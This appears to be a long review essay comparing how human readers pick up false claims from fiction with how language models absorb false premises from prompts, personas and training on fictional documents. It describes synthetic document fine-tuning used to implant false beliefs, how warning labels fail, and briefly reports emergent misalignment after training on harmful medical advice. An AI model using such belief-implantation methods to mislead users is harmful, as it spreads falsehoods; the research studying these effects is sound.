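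*Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (Fazio, Dolan and Marsh, 2015) compared stories with lists of sentences that contained the same kind of misleading references. Readers rated the story as more engaging, but in both experiments they picked up more errors from the list. Someone following a story concentrates on how events fit together and may not retain a passing remark, while someone reading a list attends to each sentence separately.

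The researchers then had some readers fill in missing letters as they read, which directs attention to individual words. These readers took more errors from the story but not from the list, presumably because people reading the list were already attending to each item. How people processed the text mattered more than how engaging they found it.

The comparison doesn't show that absorption has no effect. Lists and stories differ in more than their appeal, and absorption could make readers check claims less while the story form weakens their memory for details even more. Absorption might also matter more for a story's central message than for incidental facts. Rapp and colleagues cite several accounts that link engagement with fiction to changes in belief. Their own story includes arguments about seat belts and toothbrushing, so it is closer to persuasion than a remark about oceans is.

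Perhaps the word "fiction" itself makes readers less critical. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, tested whether such a label changes how people read. They recruited Dutch readers online, aged 12 to 93, and gave each one of four stories, none longer than 900 words. For the same story, they told some readers that the writer was a columnist who always started from a real event, and others that he wrote fiction from his imagination.

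Among the 1,742 people who completed the experiment, the label made no detectable difference to reading time, absorption or recognition of pictures of events from the story. A sample that large should have been enough to detect all but small effects. The study had no planted errors or later knowledge test, so it can't show whether the label changes what people believe. But the results don't support the idea that readers become absorbed because they know a story is invented.

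In earlier studies, readers who were told that a text came from a newspaper read it faster and remembered the events better, while those who were told it came from a novel remembered more of the exact wording. Hartung and colleagues suggest that the words "newspaper" and "novel" change people's purpose in reading. People usually read news to learn about the world and novels for the experience, and research links reading for enjoyment to less scrutiny and less attention to detail.

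In *motivated reading*, a reader's purpose affects which claims she checks. This could raise or lower the number of errors. A person reading for pleasure may accept more false claims, but if she pays less attention to details, she will also remember fewer of them. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to plant false claims in a story and separately vary whether it is labeled as fiction and whether people read it for pleasure or to learn.

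### How people keep fiction apart from fact

People usually keep invented things separate from real ones. Nobody tries to book a unicorn safari, as Gander and colleagues observe, even though few people could say where they learned that unicorns are fictional. Remembering the source can't explain this, so the framework adds two other mechanisms.

People can recognize that something they remember is fictional by reasoning from its content. A person who remembers a flying broom can conclude that it came from fiction because brooms don't fly. People can also rely on an *associative link*, a direct connection in memory between a thing and the concept of fiction. Adults know that Santa Claus is fictional even though a man who looks like him could exist and they have forgotten who told them. Gander and colleagues propose that people form this link automatically when they first take something to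 be fictional, and that without it they treat information as factual by default.

The framework divides source monitoring into automatic and deliberate forms, for a total of four mechanisms. They fail in different circumstances, and a distracting second task should affect them differently depending on when people do it.

| Mechanism | Works when | Fails when | Distraction should harm it |
|---|---|---|---|
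| Reasoning from content | The content conflicts with reality | The fiction is realistic | During recall |
| Automatic source monitoring | The memory keeps details of its source | The person attributes it to the wrong source | During learning |
| Deliberate source monitoring | The person can recall or work out the source | The source is forgotten, or mixes fact and fiction | During learning and recall |
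| Associative link | The person marked the item as fictional when learning it | The link is weak or missing | During learning |

The line about St. Petersburg could get past all four. It is realistic, so nothing in its content suggests that it is false. Identifying the source doesn't show whether the line is true, because a realistic story about travel plans contains plenty of true geography. And a reader who takes the line to be part of the real background has no reason to link it to fiction. On this account, she can remember exactly where she read it and still give it as an answer.

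The framework could also explain why readers take fewer false claims from stories with fantasy settings. A dragon or a spaceship may lead them to mark more of the surrounding detail as invented. But the data are also consistent with fantasy readers checking more of the incidental detail or remembering less of it.

These mechanisms are hypotheses. Gander and colleagues propose an experiment in which people learn new facts and fictions from several sources and later say where each item came from and whether it was fictional. If people rely on the associative link, memory for the source and memory for fictional status should be unrelated. They also predict that a distracting task during recall would impair reasoning from content but not the link. Distraction during recall should not impair automatic source monitoring either, so this second experiment could not distinguish it from the link, and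 the first is more informative.

The reasoning can become circular if researchers infer whether the link was there from whether a reader repeats the false claim. They would need to measure the link separately. For instance, they could ask some readers immediately after the story which of its claims the writer had invented, then check whether those answers predict errors on the quiz.

### Which explanations survive

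Forgetting the source is a poor explanation for errors on tests given minutes after reading. It predicts the wrong pattern for both children and older adults, and readers make the errors even when they know they are using the story. Absorption in the story is little better as an explanation for errors about incidental facts. The weaker form of default acceptance and the ease of recalling a recent claim both fit most of the results. The two are compatible because the first concerns what readers store in memory and the second concerns what they retrieve.

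These explanations may also account for different errors. In the first experiment by Houghton and colleagues, most of the additional false answers replaced blanks and other mistakes rather than correct answers. If a reader doesn't know the largest ocean and finds a plausible answer in a realistic story, she has no competing knowledge to neglect. Default acceptance of a source that is usually right about such things is enough to explain her mistake. But if she knew the answer was the Pacific and now writes "the Atlantic", the more likely cause is a recent memory that crowds out older knowledge.

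Some answers may not reflect belief. Participants who read stories and then take a quiz may guess that the two are connected and use the stories as a source of answers. Rapp and colleagues acknowledge that people draw more on what they have read when they expect that they should. Consistent with this, the stories affected people with Alzheimer's disease most when something reminded them that the answers might be there. Deliberate use of the stories can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't explain why participants believe they knew the false answers before the experiment. It also doesn't easily explain the errors participants made after Rapp and colleagues told them to answer by what is true in everyday life.

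The human leakage effect is probably a mixture of new learning, neglected knowledge and some deliberate use of the story. Nobody has measured the proportions, which should also vary with the design of the experiment. More of the effect can come from new learning when the facts are obscure, because a story can mislead people about well-known facts only if they neglect what they know. A delay of weeks also gives readers time to forget where a claim came from. Two experiments could therefore produce the same 15-point effect in people for largely different reasons.

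## Models given a fictional or false premise in the prompt

Suppose a prompt says that cats are vegetarians and then asks what families feed them. If the question is about real families, a model that answers "cabbages" has carried the premise into a factual answer, which is premise leakage. If the question is about the imagined world, a model that answers "fish" has made the opposite error, *knowledge intrusion*, by using its knowledge of real cats instead of the premise.

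Only premise leakage matches what psychologists measure in readers. Their quizzes ask about the real world and count the answers that come from the story. The readers never had to reason inside the story's world, so those experiments provide no human rate to compare with a model's rate of knowledge intrusion. Yet researchers often study both errors under the same heading, such as "counterfactual reasoning", and a model can make fewer errors of one kind by making more of the other. For example, a model that ignored every premise would never leak one, but it couldn't discuss a novel.

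### Early tests of both errors

*Counterfactual reasoning* (Li, Yu and Ettinger, 2023) used nearly the same sentences to test five models for both errors. Each model was given an opening such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them. Families would feed cats with", and the test compared the probabilities it assigned to "cabbages" and "fish". On a large set of computer-generated items, GPT-3, the strongest of the five, gave the higher probability to the word that fitted the premise in 71.3% of cases and to the word that fitted real-world knowledge in the rest.

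The test for premise leakage began the second sentence with "In reality", which made "fish" the right word. GPT-3 still preferred the premise's word in 28.0% of items, compared with 14.7% when no premise came first, a leakage effect of about 13 percentage points. On a smaller set adapted from psychology experiments, the effect was 37.5 points.

The choice of control matters here, as it does with readers. After a true premise ("Because cats are carnivores"), GPT-3 preferred the wrong word in only 2.5% of the large set. Using that rate as the baseline would nearly double the leakage effect.

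Much of the effect probably comes from word association, since "vegetarians" makes "cabbages" more likely regardless of the rest of the sentence. Adding "In reality" made little difference to most of the weaker models. RoBERTa's preference for the premise's word, for example, fell only from 61.4% to 57.3%. All five models are long out of date, but the design includes an explicit return to reality and a control without the premise, both of which some later tests lack.

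Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024), in *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, found both errors in a later group of models that included GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. They told the models to answer from a short text alone and to reply "None" if it didn't contain the answer. The sentence "If John was tall, he would have been a basketball player" doesn't show who is tall, but the models often answered questions about sentences like this instead of replying "None".

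The researchers replaced real subjects with invented ones to keep stored knowledge out of the test. The women's rights campaigner Mary Wollstonecraft, for example, became "the Zogloxians". When the hypothetical sentences used real subjects, the models often relied on stored knowledge. Dropping an "if" is a reading mistake. It becomes premise leakage only when the model presents the result as a fact about the world, and there are no real-world facts about the Zogloxians to get wrong.

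A model may also use invented material that it could have identified as invented. In *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), 13 models wrote multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in subjects such as physics and law, then answered each other's questions. They picked the "correct" option 54% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The rate was 86% when the model that wrote the question had first written a paragraph about the concept.

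When Zhou and colleagues showed models one of those paragraphs and asked whether the concept was real, the models often said no. They rejected the concept much less often when a quiz question offered the option that it did not exist. This looks like the knowledge neglect that psychologists find in people, who sometimes fail to use what they know. However, the models had less information in the quiz, where they saw only the question, than in the direct check, where they saw the whole paragraph. The standard quiz also told them to pick a letter, which is an instruction to go along with the premise.

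### Multi-step questions and irrelevant text

To answer "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?", a model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris. *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) tested this skill in GPT-4o with yes-or-no questions about causes. When the premise agreed with common knowledge, the model was right about 85% of the time, and more than 95% when it reasoned step by step. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, for example by stating that heavy rain makes deserts expand, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, even with step-by-step reasoning.

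That collapse is mostly knowledge intrusion, so it is weak evidence of whether GPT-4o would repeat a story's errors. In a more relevant condition, the researchers told the model that fatty food causes heart attacks and then asked whether heavy rain leads to flooding. The premise should have made no difference, but GPT-4o answered only about 65% of such questions correctly, or 75% with step-by-step reasoning. No condition posed the same questions without a premise, so we can't tell how many of the errors the irrelevant premise caused.

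Yamin and colleagues also found that training a model to avoid one error can cause the other. They trained a small model on artificial facts and then on questions with counterfactual premises, some relevant and some not. It quickly learned to apply the relevant premises but did poorly with irrelevant ones, apparently because it had learned to always apply the premise. This trade-off is not inevitable, since similar training raised GPT-4o's accuracy with irrelevant premises to about 90%, though it lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

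Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of irrelevant text on a much larger scale in *Stochastic Chameleons*. They put an unrelated statement before a factual sentence for the model to complete. For example, after "Honda Civic, produced by Honda", a model completed a sentence about the original language of the film *A Secret* with "Japanese" instead of "French". Across 39 kinds of fact, unrelated statements lowered Llama-3's accuracy from 47.2% to 43.1%.

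It also changed 38.3% of the model's answers. Accuracy fell only slightly because many of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another or were offset by changes in the opposite direction. In the reading experiments, too, false answers taken from a story increased much more than correct answers decreased. A test that reports only accuracy can therefore miss most of a premise's effect.

People checked 500 candidate answers that had become likely only after the statement was added. They found that 71% combined the right type of answer with something from the statement, as "Japanese" combines a language with Honda's home country. Inside the models, Cheng and colleagues found two competing routes to an answer, one based on the question and the other on the added statement. Disabling key components of the second route could turn "Japanese" back into "French".

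The statement about Honda makes no false claim about the film, so this isn't premise leakage, but it is another reason to compare a story with unrelated text rather than with no text. The models were *base models*, which have not had the further training that teaches a chatbot to answer questions. That training could change the size of the effect.

### Fictional text before a factual question

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* used material closer to fiction. 21 open models judged true statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India", first on their own and then after a list of 100 other statements. Some lists came from existing fiction and included the claim that Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. Other lists used names the researchers had generated, such as "Norminsk".

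After the fictional list, the median model no longer accepted 27% of the true city statements it had previously accepted, compared with just over half after the lists of newly invented places. Familiar fiction was also less disruptive than invented material in a test of word definitions. This fits loosely with the proposal by Gander and colleagues that people store a direct link between a thing and the concept of fiction. A model may have learned such a link for Bikini Bottom from its training text, but it can't have learned one for a newly invented place like Norminsk.

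These rates do not measure leakage, however, because a model that stops accepting that Surat is in India has not adopted any claim about Bikini Bottom. A list of imaginary cities may have made "neither true nor false" seem appropriate, and that answer counted as giving up the statement. The rates also count only the truths that a model stopped accepting, whereas a net error rate would subtract those it began to accept.

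*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closer to the reader's situation. It used conversations in which the user requests a science fiction story, the model supplies one, and factual questions follow. The researchers added both "yes" and "no" after each question, instead of collecting the model's own answers, and measured how clearly the internal activity of Gemma 3, an open Google model, separated the right answer from the wrong one.

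A story about a civilization inside the sun left this separation almost unchanged. A story about a language model, also named Gemma, becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect, and role-play had a far larger one. In one scripted conversation, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. By the end, the internal measure had reversed for questions on that subject, classifying false answers as factual and true ones as not factual, but it stayed roughly the same for general science questions.

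The result suggests that models separate an obvious story from fact more easily than they separate a role they are playing from fact. But the study used only two stories, both outlandish, whereas plausible errors in realistic fiction mislead readers most. The study also measured internal activity rather than answers, so it provides no leakage rate.

### Playing a character who is wrong

A prompt can also introduce a false premise by giving the model a role to play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether a model that plays someone with false beliefs comes to treat those beliefs as true. They used 15 historical personas: ten real people, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they prepared 120 false statements that the person would have believed,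 such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

The researchers trained a truth probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and calibrated its scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. If a model fully absorbed one of Darwin's mistakes, that statement's score should rise towards 1.

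A detailed persona prompt changed what the models said but had little effect on these scores. Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in every test reply. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, the persona's false beliefs gained 0.033 on the calibrated scale relative to false statements the persona would have rejected, and only nine of the 15 personas showed any gain.

All 15 personas showed a relative gain in Llama because the persona prompt lowered the probe's raw scores for the persona's beliefs less than for most other kinds of statement. Scores fell for every kind, including plain truths, so the gain does not mean that the beliefs had started to look true. Sturgeon and colleagues note that chat formatting alone can shift raw scores, so only the differences between kinds of statement are informative.

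They also tried methods that change a model's weights. Training Llama on 300 questions and answers in a persona's voice raised the score of that persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. To test how firmly the model held those beliefs, the researchers inserted one into the conversation as the model's own statement, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model defended the claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements the persona would also have accepted. It often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the persona, such as Darwin.

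*Emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too, had a much larger effect. In a version of Llama trained on harmful medical advice, scores rose by 0.28 for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them. The model defended 56% of the false claims in the challenge test. The medical advice also had a much larger effect than training on a character when both used the same number of training examples, so the amount of training doesn't explain the difference.

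The figures for the two kinds of training come from different statements, so they don't measure how much deeper one effect is than the other. The 56% also covers 13 categories of claim, including ordinary factual errors. The misaligned model defended these errors at high rates too, although their probe scores barely moved. It seems to have become less likely to back down in general, so its refusal to do so is weak evidence that it represents a particular claim as true.

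The prompted personas are the most relevant to a comparison with readers, because the other methods change the model's weights. The persona results suggest that a model can speak fluently as someone with false beliefs while its internal representation of truth stays largely intact. But the persona prompt was still in place during the tests, so the model's answers were given in character, not as fact. A test closer to the reading experiments would end the role-play, then ask factual questions and count how often the model's answers still reflected the character's beliefs.

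### A false statement labelled as fact

A prompt can also assert something false, which Sutradhar and Roger tested on the unmodified Qwen3-8B. When the model's instructions included a false statement under the label "facts", its *belief rate* on simple questions was 0.09, meaning that 9% of its responses used the statement without naming the prompt as the source. This is close to the 8% in the test described earlier.

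On questions that required reasoning from the false statement, the unmodified model almost always named the prompt as its source when it went along with the statement. That is better source memory than many readers show, though the model has an easier task because the text is still in its prompt. The belief rate may understate how often users would receive the false claim with no warning, because a response counted as naming its source even if the model did so only in its written reasoning, which many chatbots hide or shorten.

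However, some of the false statements described events after the model's training data ended, such as a scientific discovery in 2026. The model had nothing to check these against, so accepting them is more like trusting a news report than forgetting a known fact. The 9% is also a raw rate rather than a leakage effect.

Sutradhar and Roger used a readout of the model's internal activity and counted words like "false" among its ten strongest words. This count usually distinguished false statements from true ones, averaging 0.534 for false statements and 0.007 for true ones just after the model had read them. When a user asked whether a statement was accurate and then challenged the answer twice, the model asserted the false claim throughout in only 0.6% of conversations, or about two out of 320.

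Reading-time experiments by Wertgen and Richter, taken together with the quiz results, suggest that readers can notice something wrong with a claim and still repeat it later. The published averages don't show whether the model does the same in the 9% of responses that count as belief. Its internal signal may have been weak for those statements, so that it failed to recognise them as false, or the signal may have been strong and the model used the statements anyway. The researchers also took readings during an answer, but they did this by having the unmodified model process text written by one of their trained models, so the readings don't show what happens when that model produces a leaked answer itself.

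### What the internal measures can show

Lampinen and colleagues illustrate the main problem with truth probes by telling a model that it is "opposite day" and to give the opposite of every real answer. A probe trained on ordinary questions then reversed its scores, rating false answers as factual. The model retained its knowledge of science, but the probe had probably been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give, which in ordinary conversation is usually the true one.

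The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data, but the retrained probe's readings still reversed in the role-play conversations. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. The researchers interpret these shifts as role-playing, because a lasting change of belief would not reverse with each turn.

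Probes may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds. In the study by Sturgeon and colleagues, the personas' false beliefs scored 0.43 in Llama after persona training. Training had added only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement. Old scientific errors once convinced educated people, and textbooks still discuss them, so it isn't surprising that they score higher than random mistakes. Psychologists deliberately plant plausible errors in stories, and a probe might give those errors middling scores even without a story in the prompt.

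In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability*, the probes' judgements changed for less than 8% of the true statements, while the models' answers often changed for a quarter to a half of them. These percentages measure different things. The researchers retrained the probes with the fictional statements labelled as true and checked whether the probes' judgements of real facts changed. They did not apply the probes to models with fiction in their prompts, so the smaller percentage does not show that the models still represented these statements as true internally while giving different answers.

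Probe scores have a real but weak relationship to behaviour. Among the persona-trained models, the rate at which a model defended a claim rose from about 7% for claims with fairly low scores to 27% for those with fairly high ones. The internal evidence makes it unlikely that an explicit story or a persona prompt rewrites a model's knowledge, but it can't replace a count of wrong answers, because a false answer misleads the user even if the model's internal activity marks the claim as false.

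### When following a premise counts as leakage

The table sorts the tests by where the right answer comes from. Only tests whose right answer comes from the real world can measure premise leakage.

| Test | Text before the question | Right answer comes from | What the researchers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, "If" sentences | False supposition | The premise | Preference between two words |
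| Li and colleagues, "In reality" sentences | False supposition | The real world | Preference between two words |
| Basmov and colleagues | Hypothetical statement | The text | An answer or "None" |
| Yamin and colleagues, contradictory premise | False causal claim | The premise | Yes-or-no answer |
| Yamin and colleagues, irrelevant premise | Unrelated causal claim | The real world | Yes-or-no answer |
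| Cheng and colleagues | Unrelated statement | The real world | Completion of a factual sentence |
| *Epistemic Familiarity* | 100 fictional or invented statements | The real world | True statements given up |
| Lampinen and colleagues, stories | Science fiction story | The real world | Internal activity |
| Sturgeon and colleagues, persona prompts | A role | The role | Internal activity and defence of claims |
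| Sutradhar and Roger, unmodified model | False statement labelled as fact | Unclear | Use of the statement without naming its source |

The last case is unclear because a model has some reason to accept what is in its instructions. Companies use instructions to give a chatbot information about their products, new prices or recent events, and a model that did not rely on them would be hard to use. If a company's instructions state that its office has moved to Leeds, the model should answer Leeds even if its training data lists York. By this argument, a model that repeats a statement labelled "facts" is following instructions, and any fault lies with whoever wrote them.

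The argument is weaker when the claim is absurd. One test statement is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. No business needs a chatbot to believe that, and a person who asks about Canada's capital wants to hear "Ottawa". The argument also doesn't excuse a model that repeats an error from a story, because a story contains no instruction to accept its claims as facts.

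The wording of a question can often show whether a model should answer from the premise or from the facts. In one of their questions, Sutradhar and Roger ask how many years separated two events "based on this account", so the right answer follows the false statement. A question that begins "In reality" clearly calls for a factual answer.

A better test would include two questions about the same premise, one about the imagined world and one about the real world. A model that distinguishes the two worlds should answer them differently. Li and colleagues' sentences allow a rough version of this test. On the large set, GPT-3 preferred the premise's word 43 points more often when the sentence was about the imagined world than when it began "In reality". For RoBERTa, the difference was only 4 points, so its preference for the premise's word is almost no evidence of whether it had mistaken the premise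 for fact. On the smaller set, even GPT-3's difference was under 13 points.

Rapp and colleagues gave their readers a similar cue by telling them to answer according to what is true in everyday life. A model could receive the same instruction after reading a realistic story with a few plausible errors in it. If it still answered "St. Petersburg", the story's false premise would almost certainly have influenced its answer. The tests in the table cover parts of this design and use older or fairly small models, so their rates are a weak guide to how the strongest current models would do.

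## Models trained on fictional or invented documents

Training a model on fictional documents matches lasting human learning more closely than leaving the premise in the prompt does, because the trained model, like a reader taking a quiz, has to answer without the text.

### How synthetic document fine-tuning works

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning to give models false beliefs, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. By "belief" they mean the model behaves as if the claim were true. For each claim, they begin with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. One claim is that traders unconsciously set prices by the Fibonacci sequence, and its description includes an invented researcher, brain scans and a hedge fund that profited from the discovery.

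A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim and specific examples of each, writes the documents and revises them once. The researchers add an equal number of ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. They then train an already trained chatbot to predict this text word by word, as in its original training. A standard run uses 40,000 documents of each type to implant one claim in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

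The documents all agree with each other. In the version Sutradhar and Roger used, a final round of editing also removes hedging and any allusion to the true fact.

### How deep the belief goes

A model might repeat a claim when asked directly but ignore it everywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measure *belief depth*, the extent to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. They tested 24 false claims, from believable news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared document training with a persuasive prompt, chosen as the best of 20, and with a technique that directly edits the weights linking a subject to a fact.

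One set of tests checked whether models apply a claim they were taught to related tasks. For example, a model that believes baking requires a hotter oven should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven, and should adjust its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Models given the prompt and models trained on documents both did this for most claims, but directly edited models mostly failed.

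The researchers then challenged the belief by telling models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models given the claim only in a prompt often abandoned it, while the document-trained models usually kept it. Some document-trained models even tried to persuade their opponent with details from the invented world, though they were more likely to give up the most absurd claims.

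The last tests examined internal activity. After either prompting or document training, ordinary truth probes classified most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Persona prompts had only a small effect on probe scores, possibly because they assigned a role, while these prompts asserted the claims outright. A probe may also track the answer that a prompt calls for. Slocum and colleagues then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to tell implanted false claims from true ones. These probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

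Training instilled plausible false claims more successfully than implausible ones. On most measures, the probability the model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well training instilled the claim. Readers show a similar pattern, accepting that Saturn is the largest planet but not that Pluto is. The trained models could also be inconsistent. One used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

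Extra reasoning time made little difference. When the researchers had a trained Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), it reversed its position in at most 10% of its chains of reasoning. Readers benefit from checking a claim while they read it, but in these models the checking happened only after training had changed the knowledge it required. Ordinary training has no earlier step for rejecting a claim, because it adjusts the weights to make the text more likely whether or not the text is true.

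The models also had little that resembles source memory. Slocum and colleagues told some of them that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. After the simplest form of document training, without the tag or the web pages, models sometimes named the implanted subject. But they named it about as often when told that the information was true, so they were probably naming whatever subject they produced most readily. With the tag and the web pages added, they could hardly ever name it.

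### Labels that mark a document as false or fictional

A model can often identify a training document as artificial, much as a reader knows that a novel is fiction, but this seems to do little to stop the model from learning the document's claims. Before training, Llama rated the documents on many of the claims as very likely to be machine-written, and it learned the claims anyway. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none also made little difference.

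Slocum and colleagues then put a notice at the top of every document, stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts, and another described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. The models could identify the documents as untrustworthy when asked, so they had understood the notices.

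Labels that mark a text as fiction do not work much better. After fine-tuning on documents with a fiction label at both the beginning and the end, models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Researchers call this *negation neglect*. The figure counts how often models recognised the claims as fictional and has no untrained control, so it does not measure a leakage effect. But it does show that the models learned the content much better than the label.

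Changing the training update can fix this. Training normally computes a *gradient*, which specifies how each weight should change to make a batch of text more likely. In the altered method, a separate module edits the gradient before it reaches the weights, so that the model learns the content together with a stance towards it (here, that it is fiction). Researchers train the module once for a given model and training set-up, then freeze it and apply it to new documents. With the module, models identified the claims as fictional about 91% of the time, even though the documents no longer carried labels. The effect lasted through further training that pushed the model back towards the claim.

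The models can therefore store the information that something is fictional, but they mostly don't learn it from ordinary training on labelled documents. In the terms Gander and colleagues use for people, the model has kept the claim without the link to fiction.

Slocum and colleagues also succeeded by training a model on conversations in which its instructions described the claims as false and told it to pretend they were true. When they removed the instructions after training, the belief was gone. A similar instruction at the top of documents helped only partly. The researchers suggest that the training changes the role the model is playing and leaves its ordinary knowledge alone. It may also matter that the instructions already contained the false account, which left the model less to learn. That can't be the whole explanation, because the longest warning label also summarised the false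 account and did not prevent the belief.

This condition is probably the most like reading a novel, because the model takes part in a pretence instead of processing a report with a warning attached. It doesn't support the idea that models absorb whatever fiction they train on. The 9% result comes from labelled documents, and a label at each end is a much weaker signal than a story that reads like fiction on every page.

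### Reality drift

Training on invented documents can also change how a model treats fictional things that the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this *reality drift* in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. They trained models on documents about an AI system with an unusual habit, such as promoting animal welfare. The documents feature an invented company, Nexus Research, and its assistant, PRISM-4.

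To measure the drift, they give a model a question and the start of an answer, such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is", and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. The score is the share that goes to "real", averaged over seven wordings and several sets of instructions. The test covers 50 real names, 49 from well-known fiction and 47 that the researchers made up, such as Orrenhaus Labs. Two quantities follow from it:

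separation = average score for real names − average score for fictional or made-up names

reality drift = separation before training − separation after training

In Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the score for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%, and the score for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, rose from 3% to 53%. Nothing in the training documents was about either of them.

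Nutter and colleagues suspected that the documents were disrupting *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. So they trained a copy of the model saved before post-training and added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. Harry Potter's score then rose only to 25%. The table gives the average separation in percentage points for two models, each trained on four different habits.

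| Model and comparison | Before training | Finished assistant trained directly | Changes learned on earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, real and well-known fictional names | 84.8 | 38.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, real and made-up names | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, real and well-known fictional names | 86.5 | 50.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, real and made-up names | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |

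The improvement came with a weaker trained habit, at least in Llama. On a 100-point scale for how strongly the model showed the habit, direct training scored 74.6, the earlier-checkpoint method 42.5, and the untrained model 27.2. But both methods led the models to treat Nexus Research and PRISM-4 as real.

A tag at the start of each training document also reduced the drift. The tag is in the model's input during training, but the model does not learn to produce it. This ties the content to a cue that is missing from ordinary conversation. In the directly trained models, the average score fell from 51.7% to 25.7% for well-known fiction and from 58.8% to 27.7% for made-up names. The habit also weakened by 12.8 points.

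The 55% score often compares two unlikely words, because for most of the wordings "real" and its alternative together typically had less than a 5% chance of coming next. The score therefore doesn't mean that Qwen would tell more than half its users that Harry Potter exists. Nutter and colleagues checked this by letting the models write their own continuations and having another model judge them. By that measure, the directly trained Qwen separated real names from well-known fiction by about 68 points instead of 39. It separated real names from made-up ones by only about 40 points, so its difficulty with unfamiliar inventions seems more serious than its difficulty with Harry Potter.

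Truth probes suggest that models lost the distinction between fact and fiction more than they came to represent fiction as true. In Qwen, the average probe score for real names fell from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up names rose only from 45% to 50%.

The content of the documents probably matters too. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen on false facts instead of unusual habits, the separation between real and made-up names fell by about 20 points, compared with 56 for the habits. Documents that present an invented company as real may lead a model to treat unfamiliar names in general as real, though the two experiments differ in other ways. In a similar test by Sutradhar and Roger on the smaller Qwen3-8B, models trained on documents about a single fact lost the ability to tell real names from invented ones. A model trained on documents about roughly a thousand facts, with each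 document preceded by its fact in the prompt, kept most of that ability. That model's training also included some true facts and ordinary instructions, so the number of facts may not be the only reason.

The reading experiments didn't test for anything like reality drift, but it would be very surprising if a false statement about the capital of Russia made a reader less sure that Harry Potter is fictional.

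### One sentence against thousands of documents

A reader in these experiments typically meets a false claim once, in a sentence or a short conversation. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents per claim, and found that belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 50 to 250 hours to read that much, and about 1,000 hours to read the 40,000 documents in the standard run.

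People look far more suggestible than models per exposure. A single false statement raised readers' errors by 9 to 32 points, depending on how the researchers counted them, while a model may need thousands of documents before it changes its answer. Models look worse when only the final error rates are compared, because a full course of training implants many plausible claims almost completely. A fair comparison would need curves showing how the error rate grows with exposure in both people and models. The data for readers cover only a few low levels of exposure. Marsh and colleagues, for example, found that repeated reading increases the effect.

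The number of documents needed also depends on how much each document is allowed to change the model's weights. Experimenters have no equivalent setting to adjust in a human reader. When Slocum and colleagues restricted training to a very small set of parameters, one pass through the documents worked much less well, but ten passes restored most of the effect. For the more plausible claims, they could also use far fewer different documents if they repeated them more often.

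Models trained on paraphrases of a single description answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but they were much worse at applying the claim to related problems. The quizzes in the reading experiments consist of direct questions, which are the easiest of these tests. A reader's answer of "St. Petersburg" doesn't show whether she would rely on it when planning a trip to the Kremlin.

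### Does ordinary pretraining have the same effect?

*Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict a huge and varied collection of text, usually including many novels. If training on fiction always turned its claims into beliefs, we would expect finished models to hold many false beliefs from novels, such as that Hogwarts is a real school.

They mostly aren't, as Qwen3-14B's scores before the extra training show. That result is partly due to the design, because Nutter and colleagues dropped question wordings and names that the models handled badly before that training. They kept seven of 15 wordings and 151 of 156 names. The models still clearly identify the famous inventions as invented.

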